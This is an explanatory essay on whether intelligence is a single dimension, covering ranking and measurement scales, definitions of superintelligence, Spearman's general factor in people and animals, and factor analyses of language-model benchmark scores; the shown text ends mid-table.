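# Is General Intelligence a Single Dimension, and What Does the Answer Mean for Superintelligence Forecasts?

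## What it would mean for intelligence to be one dimension

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of mental work. Much of the debate about where AI is heading assumes that minds can be placed along a single line, with mice near the bottom, people higher up, and a future superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) well above people. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model of intelligence and reject it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They also point out that a curve showing intelligence growing exponentially over time requires some order among intelligences, because otherwise they couldn't be plotted on the vertical axis.

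An ability profile is a list of a system's scores on many kinds of task, before they are combined into one number. A calculator scores very high on arithmetic and near zero on everything else. A bat scores high on reading sonar echoes, which people do badly. Given a collection of these profiles, "intelligence is one dimension" can mean three different things.

Saying that intelligence is one dimension can mean that minds can be ranked. This is the weakest claim, because any formula that turns a profile of abilities into a single number will produce a ranking. A decathlon has a winner because athletics officials agreed on tables that convert times and distances into points, and those tables would work just as well if fast runners were very bad at the shot put.

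Saying that intelligence is one dimension can mean that abilities correlate, so that individuals who do well at one task tend to do well at the others. This is an empirical claim about a population, and it could turn out to be false. It holds for people, and the general factor, or *g*, is the statistical summary of those correlations.

Calling intelligence one dimension can also mean that one underlying cause produces all the abilities. Correlation between abilities is not enough to show this. Children who read a lot learn more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier, so reading and vocabulary can rise together without a common cause.

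People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it settled another. IQ tests are the usual example. Language models now score above the human average on these tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that the link between solving test puzzles and having wider abilities holds, at best, within one species. If that link held for every kind of mind, the scores would be strong evidence about the models' general ability.

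### Three systems, three tasks

Take three systems and mark each of them out of ten on three tasks.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.67 | 4.8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

B scores one point higher than C on every task, so it beats C under any positive weights. The order of A and B depends on the weights. With equal weights, A beats B, 6.67 to 6. With 60 percent of the weight on the third task, A drops to 4.8, below both B and C.

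A's rank depends on how much weight task 3 gets, even though A's abilities stay the same. Let *w* be task 3's share of the total weight. A's average is 9(1 − *w*) + 2*w*, or 9 − 7*w*, while B's stays at 6 and C's at 5. So A ranks first when *w* is below 3/7 (about 43 percent), second when *w* is between 3/7 and 4/7 (about 57 percent), and last when *w* is above 4/7.

B *dominates* C, meaning that it is at least as good at every task and better at some. Dominance is a partial order. If X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z, but some pairs, such as A and B, are unranked because neither dominates the other. A total order ranks every pair, as when a school lines up its pupils by height. The linear model amounts to the claim that minds have a total order that isn't arbitrary.

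Any fixed set of task weights produces a total order, apart from ties. All weightings agree on the order of A and B exactly when one dominates the other. If each is ahead on at least one task, then putting enough weight on a task where A leads will rank A first, and likewise for B.

This makes dominance a demanding test, and more tasks make it more demanding. If scores on different tasks were unrelated and each comparison between two systems were a coin toss, the chance that either system would dominate the other would be 1 in 4 with three tasks and 1 in 512 with ten. When scores are correlated, so that the same individuals tend to be good at everything, dominance is far more common and the choice of weights matters less. The statistical evidence is therefore relevant to the ranking question, even though the two claims are distinct.

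People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on limits. If everyone accepts that task 3 deserves no more than 40 percent of the weight, then A beats B whatever its exact weight, by 6.2 to 6 in the worst case.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main argument against a single scale concerns the weights. They imagine someone who sorts all cognitive work into task types, weights the types, scores a system on each, and combines the results, perhaps with a rule that very poor performance on an important task lowers the total. (A rule that judged each system by its worst task would put A last, with a 2.) If one model gives the system a score of, say, 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different score. This looks like a sound objection to there being one correct number. It is a weaker objection to rankings, because rival models can give every system different scores and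 still rank the systems in the same order, as they must with B and C. How often they would give the same order for real minds depends on those minds' profiles. Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to conceding this when they write that a linear scale loses information to the extent that the correlations are weak.

### How much a number can bear

A ranking supports fewer claims than people like to make with it, even if everyone accepts it. The standard terms for types of measurement come from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. Queensborough Community College's *Levels of Measurement* recounts that he set out four levels in the journal *Science* in 1946. They are nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio. Numbers at the nominal level are only labels, like those on players' shirts.

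An ordinal scale gives only an order. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a summary of Stevens's scheme, uses the hardness of minerals as an example. Diamond, at 10, scratches corundum, at 9, which scratches topaz, at 8, but those two steps need not be the same size. On an interval scale the steps are equal but the zero is arbitrary. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 20 degrees Celsius is about 293 and 10 degrees is about 283, a difference of 3.5 percent. Kelvin is a ratio scale, as length is, and "twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale. The textbook *Introductory Statistics* applies this to people. Someone who scores 30 has twice as much of an attribute as someone who scores 15 only if a score of zero means having none of it.

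Stevens classed raw test scores as ordinal and listed standard scores, which include IQ, as interval with a question mark. Neither scale supports ratios, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70.

Unless the size of a point means something, a ranking by average also depends partly on the marking scheme. If we marked high scores on tasks 1 and 2 in the table more severely, so that a 9 became a 7 while the 5s and 6s stayed the same, the systems would keep the same order on each task. But A's profile would become (7, 7, 2), its equal-weight average would fall to 5.33, and B would come first. This kind of re-marking doesn't affect dominance, which depends only on which system is ahead on each task.

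Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use Stevens's categories to guide the design of statistical software have ignored both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Their dispute is about how to analyse data, and it doesn't change the fact that some claims require more from a scale than others. "This machine is smarter than any human" requires only an ordinal scale. "The gap between a chimpanzee and a person is bigger than the gap between a dull person and a clever one" requires an interval scale. "Its intelligence doubled last year" requires a ratio scale, which no intelligence test in common use provides.

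### Ultraintelligence, superintelligence and AGI

The best-known definitions of a machine beyond human ability don't use an overall scale. The earliest influential one comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is dominance by a wide margin over the best human at each activity. "All" includes designing machines, which led Good to predict an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines.

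Most people now use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom rightly says in an endnote that this is very similar to Good's definition, but it is looser in two ways. "Virtually all" permits exceptions, and "of interest" means someone has to choose which domains count. The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, because it is smart only at chess.

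Thirty pages later, Bostrom rephrases this to say that a superintelligence greatly outperforms "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", which raises the human standard and lowers the number of domains. He calls this "still quite vague" and says that quite different kinds of system could meet it. He describes three: a mind like a human one but much faster, a large collective of smaller minds, and a mind of higher quality. He writes that "there may be no definite ordering" of which could directly do more. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, compares them to the ways a baker can be better, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Someone who thinks ten times as fast should find a fact on the internet about ten times as quickly, but it is much less clear what it would mean to multiply the quality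 of thought by ten.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is roughly as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a 2025 Google DeepMind statement that describes it as "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". They also cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who holds that generality and human-level ability are separate ideas, and that researchers aim for human level mostly because it is a more concrete target.

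A machine with an uneven profile can meet one of these definitions and not another. Suppose A in the table is a machine and B is a person. A is ahead on two of the three tasks, so it has a fair claim to be AGI under DeepMind's definition, but it falls well short of ultraintelligence under Good's. If A improved further on only the first two tasks, whether it could count as superintelligent under Bostrom's definition would depend on whether task 3 is "of interest".

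### Does Bostrom's book use three meanings of intelligence?

One critic thinks the book fails because of this looseness. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay written for the effective altruism community, accuses Bostrom of using three different conceptions of intelligence: the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks humans can perform (page 22), a measurable quantity along a single dimension (pages 70 and 76), and skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning (page 107).

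The critic objects that different steps of Bostrom's argument rely on different conceptions of intelligence. The claim that a superintelligence would be better than people at building AI relies on the broad list of human tasks, which includes building AI. The claim that its intelligence would then grow in proportion to its current level requires intelligence to be a single quantity. Bostrom later defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The critic finds this plausible for a bare planner but very hard to believe of a machine that can do everything humans do, including reflect on its own goals. The critic concludes that no single conception makes all the steps likely.

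All three usages are in the book, though some of the page references are more useful than others. Page 22 defines superintelligence, not intelligence. Page 70 has a drawing of a line running from mouse to chimp to village idiot to Einstein, but Bostrom explains in an endnote that he used a single dimension "to keep the drawing simple" and that a surface in many dimensions would serve as well. The critic also likens the single quantity to IQ, "which Bostrom even mentions", but Bostrom mentions it on page 93 in order to dismiss it. He writes that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, or even whether it had as much general intelligence as a normal adult. He instead uses a profile of six strategically important skills, including hacking, social manipulation and technology research.

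Bostrom's equation for the rate of change of intelligence, on pages 75 and 76, is harder to excuse. The equation is d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, where *O* is the effort going into improving the system and *R* is the system's resistance to improvement. He sets the machine's own effort equal to *I* and derives exponential growth. For this to work, *I* must be a single quantity rather than a list of abilities. Bostrom says that the scenario is only an illustration, and in an endnote he singles out the machine's skill at redesigning itself as the ability that matters most. A charitable reader could therefore take *I* to be that one skill, although the text calls it intelligence.

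On page 107, Bostrom tells the reader that he is using "intelligence" in a narrower sense, to mean skill at forecasting, planning and fitting means to ends. Using a word in several senses is a fault only when an argument needs it to keep one meaning, and in places Bostrom argues for the step from a narrow sense to a broad one. On page 92, he says that a machine good enough at improving intelligence could acquire whatever other abilities it lacked. That claim about machines may be wrong, but it doesn't confuse two meanings of the word. The critic's case is strongest against the growth equation and much weaker against the definition of superintelligence, which never required intelligence to be a single quantity.

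This raises three questions. Is intelligence one-dimensional in people, animals or AI systems, and if so, in which of the three senses? Do gains in ability bring drawbacks, such as less stable behaviour or a tendency to withdraw from tasks and people? Which forecasts about superintelligence depend on a single scale?

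## The general factor in people and other animals

Some of the first good evidence that human abilities correlate came from schoolchildren. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published a study of "general intelligence" in 123 people, most of them pupils at two schools. At a village school in Berkshire, he tested how finely the 24 oldest children could distinguish notes, shades and weights. Their teachers ranked them by cleverness in class, and the two oldest children ranked the others by common sense out of school. At a preparatory school for boys, Spearman compared the pupils' rankings in four subjects with their ear for pitch and their musical talent.

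All the correlations at the preparatory school were positive. (A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
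| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Psychologists now call this pattern the *positive manifold*: scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across the individuals tested.

Spearman also noticed that the numbers almost always shrink from left to right and from top to bottom. A single shared factor would produce this pattern. If each ability depends partly on the shared factor and partly on something of its own, the correlation between two abilities is the product of their *loadings*, meaning each ability's correlation with the factor. Abilities with loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.63. The numbers in any two rows of the table should therefore have a constant ratio. The classics figures for English, mathematics, pitch and music are 1.16, 1.04, 1.02 and 1.11 times the French ones, so the ratio is fairly close to constant. Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual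 activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)".

Spearman's evidence was weaker than his conclusion required. Some of the correlations came from only 22 boys. In the village, the sense tests correlated with the rankings of intelligence at just 0.38 on average, and Spearman raised this to about 1 by correcting for measurement error. Such error pulls correlations towards zero, so he adjusted for how well his measures agreed among themselves. The intelligence rankings correlated with each other at 0.55 and the sense tests at 0.25, so he divided 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25, which is 0.37. If the sense tests had correlated with each other at 0.35 instead, the corrected correlation would have been 0.87, and 24 children are too few to tell 0.25 from 0.35.

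Contrary evidence came from Columbia University, where mental tests had correlated with students' course grades at only 0.06 on average. Spearman objected that the Columbia staff had rushed through 22 tests in 45 minutes while also noting the shape of each student's nose and ears. Later research has supported him on the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different mental tests to correlate positively. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, count it among the most replicated findings in the study of individual differences.

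### How to extract a factor

Suppose people take four tests, of vocabulary, arithmetic, mental rotation and memory, and the scores on every pair of tests correlate at 0.5. The simplest way to extract a general factor is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people.

1. Rescale each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The four tests then have a total variance of 4.
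2. Look for the weights that give the weighted sum the largest variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise anyone could inflate the variance by using bigger weights. The four tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of ½.
3. Work out the variance of that sum. Each test contributes ¼ × 1, which makes 1 in total. Each of the 12 ordered pairs of tests contributes ¼ × 0.5, which makes 1.5. The variance is 2.5. Mathematicians call this the largest *eigenvalue* of the table of correlations, and with equal correlations there is a shortcut to it: 1 + 3 × 0.5.
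4. Divide by the total. The first component carries 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5 percent. Three further components carry 0.5 each.

If the tests were unrelated, each component would carry 25 percent.

These steps don't depend on why the tests correlate. Any process that makes every pair of the tests correlate at 0.5 will produce a component that accounts for 62.5 percent of the variance.

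The percentage also depends on the number of tests and the method. With *n* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give 55 percent, and the share falls towards 50 percent as tests are added. Factor analysis in the strict sense models only the variance that the tests have in common. It would give each of the four tests a loading of 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) and the general factor 50 percent of the variance.

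Real test batteries are close to this example. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in intelligence tests (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*). Burkart and colleagues put the share at about 40 percent.

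The choice of tests in a battery makes surprisingly little difference to *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies the same mathematics to AI benchmarks, cites a 2004 study by Johnson and colleagues in which the *g* factors from independently built batteries correlated above 0.95. Two broad batteries will therefore rank a group of people in almost the same order, and the choice of weights matters much less for people than it did for the three made-up systems in the previous section. But about half of the variance in test scores lies outside *g*, so two people with the same overall score can still have quite different ability profiles.

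### Broad abilities, narrow abilities and Gardner

Even the marks of Spearman's schoolboys didn't fit a single factor perfectly. Marks in Latin translation and Latin grammar had something in common that was absent from marks in French prose and French dictation. Later researchers found many such clusters, and most researchers now arrange abilities in a hierarchy.

The standard version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It draws on Carroll's 1993 reanalysis of more than 460 data sets. The model has *g* at the top and broad abilities below it, of which Gignac and Szodorai show ten. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge), comprehension-knowledge (using what one has learned), visual processing, short-term memory and processing speed. Each covers several narrow abilities.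 For example, fluid reasoning includes induction, and auditory processing includes telling speech sounds apart. The model is also the basis of a proposed test for AGI.

Conway and colleagues argue that the hierarchy, which people often call a theory of intelligence, is an excellent model of how test scores vary together but not a psychological theory, because it doesn't explain how anyone solves a problem. The objection seems right, since several different explanations of why scores vary together would fit the same hierarchy.

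The best-known rejection of *g* came from the American psychologist Howard Gardner. In 1983, he proposed that people have several separate intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and interpersonal ones. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model already allows for distinct abilities. But if Gardner's intelligences are supposed to be independent, so that skill with words doesn't predict skill with numbers, the positive manifold contradicts his theory. This has been psychometricians' main reply. Scores on linguistic, logical and spatial tests correlate with one another in ordinary batteries. Even musical talent, which most people would expect to be separate, correlated at 0.40 to 0.63 with everything else that Spearman measured. Such correlations allow for many exceptions, and Spearman noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top of the class. The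 psychometricians' reply is weaker for interpersonal and bodily skills, because standard batteries contain few tests of them.

### Four explanations for the same correlations

Psychologists agree much more about whether the positive manifold exists than about what causes it. Each of the four main explanations can account for the table of 0.5 correlations.

The oldest explanation for the general factor is a *common cause*, a single property of the brain or mind that varies between people and affects performance on every test. Spearman suggested mental energy, and others have proposed processing speed, working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds), brain size or the efficiency of neurons. If each test has a loading of 0.71 on this property, and the tests have nothing else in common, each pair of tests correlates at about 0.5.

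In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed *sampling*, the idea that the mind contains many small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test uses some of them. If there are 1,000 bonds and each test uses a random 500, two tests will share about 250, half of what each one uses, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5 even though no bond is general. If anyone could build tests that each used a single process, the correlations would vanish.

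In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues offered a third explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities help one another grow during childhood. For instance, a better memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. They compare the mind to a lake. If clean water, plants and fish support one another, lakes that are healthy in one respect will tend to be healthy in the others, even though no single "lake factor" makes them so.

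Their model borrows its equations from ecology. Ability *i* grows at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is its current level, *a*ᵢ its speed of growth, *K*ᵢ the limit that it would reach alone, and *M*ᵢⱼ the help it gets from ability *j*. When growth stops, this simplifies to *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. Each ability ends up at its own limit plus a small share of every other ability.

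The simulation covered 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Each person's 16 limits were drawn independently, so people with a high limit for memory were no more likely to have a high limit for language. When abilities did not help one another, the correlations between them were close to zero. When each ability was raised by 5 percent of the level of each of the others (*M* = 0.05), the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. With an average limit of 3, abilities settle at about 12, because 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. Small differences between people in their average limit therefore affect all their abilities. Two simulated people may have the same high *g* score, one because of a high limit for memory and the other because of a high limit for language, which could not happen if *g* were a single cause.

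*Process overlap theory*, from Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, is a more specific descendant of Thomson's idea. In this theory, people answer test questions using both domain-specific processes, such as spatial or verbal ones, and processes of executive attention, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Many kinds of test need some executive processes, but no single process is necessary for all of them. A person has to succeed in each domain separately, so the chances multiply. Someone with a 0.9 chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 0.5 chance of managing the executive part has a 0.45 chance of solving it, and perfect spatial ability would raise that only to 0.5. Scores on many different tests correlate because executive attention limits performance on all of them. Conway and colleagues admit that the theory does not yet specify exactly which processes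 the executive system contains.

### What could separate them

Better measurements of the same correlations won't settle the matter, because a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlation table (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017, *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*). Other kinds of evidence are more useful.

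The most direct evidence for a common cause of *g* would be finding it. Working memory is a strong candidate, since Burkart and colleagues report that it correlates with *g* at 0.72 on average. But Conway and colleagues cite evidence that working memory is itself a collection of processes, in which case we would still need to explain what links them. After a century of looking, researchers have not agreed on the cause. This counts against a common cause, though not decisively, because a property of the whole brain could be hard to isolate.

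Data from childhood can also test mutualism, under which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they develop. Scores in the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18, which fits this account. Gilles Gignac has argued against mutualism on the grounds that *g* is already stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan have published a rebuttal, and the dispute is unresolved.

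Training may be the cleanest test, because an experimenter can raise one ability and see whether the others improve. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who, after about 250 hours of practice, could repeat back 68 and 82 digits, when a typical adult manages about seven. Such gains rarely spread. In one study, training people to remember digits didn't even help them remember letters. This counts against mutualism, but less than it seems to, because the model requires only weak links between abilities, some of which can be missing or negative, and the links operate over years of childhood rather than weeks of drill.

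Brain damage seems to provide evidence against sampling. If every test draws on a large random sample of processes, an injury should impair every ability a little, but some injuries impair only one. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck made this objection, and added that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, and that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. These are good objections to random sampling of bonds, but weaker ones to process overlap theory, in which the sampling isn't random. Van der Maas and colleagues also doubt that all the findings behind these objections are robust.

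Finally, researchers can test the same people many times. Schmiedek and colleagues (2020) gave 101 people nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. To some extent, a person's good days on one test were also good days on others, especially for working memory and memory for events, but these correlations were weaker than those found by comparing different people. The shared variation within a person could come from a single cause or from something as ordinary as sleep.

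The explanations are compatible, and van der Maas and colleagues suggest that common causes, sampling and mutualism may all contribute. Human abilities correlate strongly, but nobody has shown that a single cause produces the correlations.

### Weaker correlations among high scorers

Spearman later reported that test scores correlate less strongly among more able people, so that *g* explains less of the variance in their scores. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

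Individual studies have disagreed about the effect, and it can easily arise by accident from the choice of test or sample. A test with too few hard questions squeezes the best scores together, which weakens their correlations with other measures. Selecting people for high ability has the same result because it narrows the range of scores. Spearman used this in 1904 to explain some of the low correlations found at Columbia. A meta-analysis by Blum and Holling (2017) nevertheless found the effect across studies, so it is probably real.

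A single number describes a very able person's profile less well than an average person's. One natural explanation comes from process overlap theory, according to which weak executive attention limits some people's performance on almost everything, while the scores of people it rarely limits depend more on their specific strengths.

### Other animals

If *g* came from something only people have, such as language or schooling, other animals wouldn't have it. Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) lists reports of a general factor in non-human primates, mice, dogs and some birds, typically accounting for about 40 percent of the variance. The most thorough work is on mice. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure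 in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024), the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 percent of the variance in repeated experiments with five learning tasks, and mice that do well on the tasks tend to have better working memory.

Burkart and colleagues want evidence that a statistical general factor in animals goes along with reasoning and flexible behaviour. Without it, an animal's mind might still be a bundle of specialised adaptations, like the spatial memory of birds that hide food, which is no use to them for anything else. They find that rodent studies increasingly provide this evidence, but that hardly anyone has looked for it in primates or birds.

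The most important evidence on the other side is a meta-analysis by Poirier and colleagues (2020), *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, which collected 555 correlations between cognitive abilities in animals. The average correlation was 0.185 (95 percent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), less than half the human figure. Poirier and colleagues describe the result as "relatively weak support" for general intelligence.

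This can be consistent with the reports that *g* explains about 40 percent of the variance in animals, as it does in people, because the first component's share depends on the number of tests as well as how strongly they correlate. Five tests that correlate at 0.185 give a first component that explains (1 + 4 × 0.185)/5, or 35 percent, of the variance. Five tests that correlate at 0.475, as human tests do, give 58 percent. Five unrelated tests give 20 percent, and more in a small sample, where some correlations arise by chance. "About 40 percent" is therefore much weaker evidence of a general factor when it comes from a handful of animal tasks than from a long human battery, so the average correlation is the better figure to compare.

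*A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* (2019), a study of pheasants, notes that earlier searches for a general factor typically used fewer than 20 animals. Three of those searches each produced 15 correlations, of which 8, 6 and 12 were below 0.25. Poirier and colleagues warn that the usual statistical methods can produce spurious results when researchers misapply them.

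The weak average correlation might understate the true one. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023) points out that nobody knows whether low correlations between animal tasks reflect separate abilities or imprecise measurement. By Spearman's correction, if animals' scores on each task correlated at only 0.4 with their scores on the same task another day, an observed correlation of 0.185 between two tasks would correspond to a true one of 0.46. Researchers need to measure this day-to-day correlation before they can make the correction, and they often haven't.

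A positive result could also mislead, because many of the standard animal tasks involve learning which of several cues leads to food. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022), a study of wild birds, notes that one mechanism for learning associations could produce the correlations without any more general ability. Not every study finds a single general factor. Song sparrows gave two factors, and Aellen and colleagues (2022) found no general factor in cleaner fish, although Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023) reanalysed the data in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*

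Several biologists and psychologists object to the whole approach. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, reply to Burkart and colleagues that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait, so it can't explain how minds evolved. Another reply, Arden and Zietsch's *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (2017), makes a similar point in its title. The same argument takes place over human intelligence, but the animal data are weaker. Abilities probably correlate within some species, most clearly in mice, but the correlations are too small and the samples too poor to show that animals in general have anything like the human *g*.

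### What *g* and IQ cannot measure

Even a strong positive manifold in every species wouldn't let us rank the species by intelligence. A correlation describes how individuals differ from the average of their own group, and it stays the same if the whole group gets better or worse. If everyone could suddenly remember twice as many digits, the correlations between memory and other tests wouldn't change. And if everyone were an exact copy of one brilliant person, they would all still be brilliant, but there would be no differences to correlate and hence no *g*.

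*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* calls the *g* factor "populational", meaning that it is a feature of the sample, not a measure of how general any one mind is. There is no particular reason to expect the weights that best summarise differences between people to be right for comparing a person with an octopus. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) endorses the view that there is no agreed quantitative scale for ranking species by intelligence, and recommends comparing specific abilities instead.

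IQ has the same limit in a more extreme form, because an IQ is essentially a rank. Test makers give a test to a large sample of people, put them in order, and convert each position into a score on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) of 15. About 1 person in 44 has an IQ of 130 or higher, which is two standard deviations above average. About 1 in 32,000 reaches 160. An IQ of 195 would be about 1 in 8 billion, or roughly the top-ranked person alive. No test could identify that person, because test makers try out their questions on thousands of people, not billions.

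An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average. On the bell curve, that is a rank of about 1 in 10⁷⁸⁴, but only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. IQ scores represent ranks among people, so a score with no possible rank doesn't describe a level of intelligence. A machine that answered every question on an IQ test correctly would get the highest score in the test's tables, and so would a machine a million times more capable. To give "IQ 1,000" a meaning, someone would have to decide what abilities it requires, and IQ tests provide no basis for that decision.

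## The general factor in AI systems

AI researchers can repeat Spearman's exercise with language models in place of schoolchildren and benchmarks as the tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then correlate the columns and extract factors as they would for people.

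The arithmetic carries over easily, but the population is odd. Nobody built Spearman's schoolboys to beat a rival firm's schoolboys at French.

### From three factors to one

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found that three factors best fitted the scores of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. Comprehension explained 33 percent of the variance, next-word prediction 31 percent and reasoning 17 percent. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, slightly more than human tests do. Burnell and colleagues concluded that the abilities of language models "are not monolithic". But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the fit was poor, at 0.70 on a standard index where psychologists usually want at least 0.90.

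A much larger study soon found evidence to the contrary. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they tried to group the benchmarks into separate abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They got one with a general factor, which explained 65.6 percent of the variance, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the general factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked like accumulated knowledge and they found little sign of fluid reasoning.

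These results conflict less than they seem to. If 27 tasks correlate at 0.56 on average, the first principal component must explain at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27 of the variance, or 58 percent. Burnell's three factors also correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51. So the same data contain a strong general component and some narrower abilities beneath it, much as human data do. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict to researchers using factor analysis without meeting its preconditions, including a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need a different one.

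*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) later found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. The factor explained 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

Haznitrama and colleagues took this as a sign that the benchmarks are redundant, and gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening any it can infer are empty. GPT-5's score on a picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description, although the text contained no new information. Overall scores on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with a broad benchmark average, but scores on one part, a set of IQ-style picture puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09. Ten models are too few for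 either figure to be reliable, but a reasonable test of ability may be almost unrelated to the general factor.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, with 33, 31 and 17 percent of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 66 percent |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75 percent |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | A first component with 90 percent |
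| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | One dominant factor with 72 percent of the *shared* variance |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the methods differ and short batteries give higher percentages. All except Burnell's are still well above the 40 to 60 percent typical for people.

### Has the factor already peaked?

Krakauer asks how the general factor has changed over time. The full data set covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the scores are missing, because old models were never tested on the new benchmarks and companies stop reporting scores on the old ones. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82.

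Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science). The first component explained 90 percent of the variance in their scores, but this figure depends heavily on which benchmarks and models are included. Adding a sixth benchmark, a harder version of MMLU, reduces the number of models with complete scores to nine and the share of variance explained to 62 percent.

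Krakauer then drops GPQA and splits the models by release date.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
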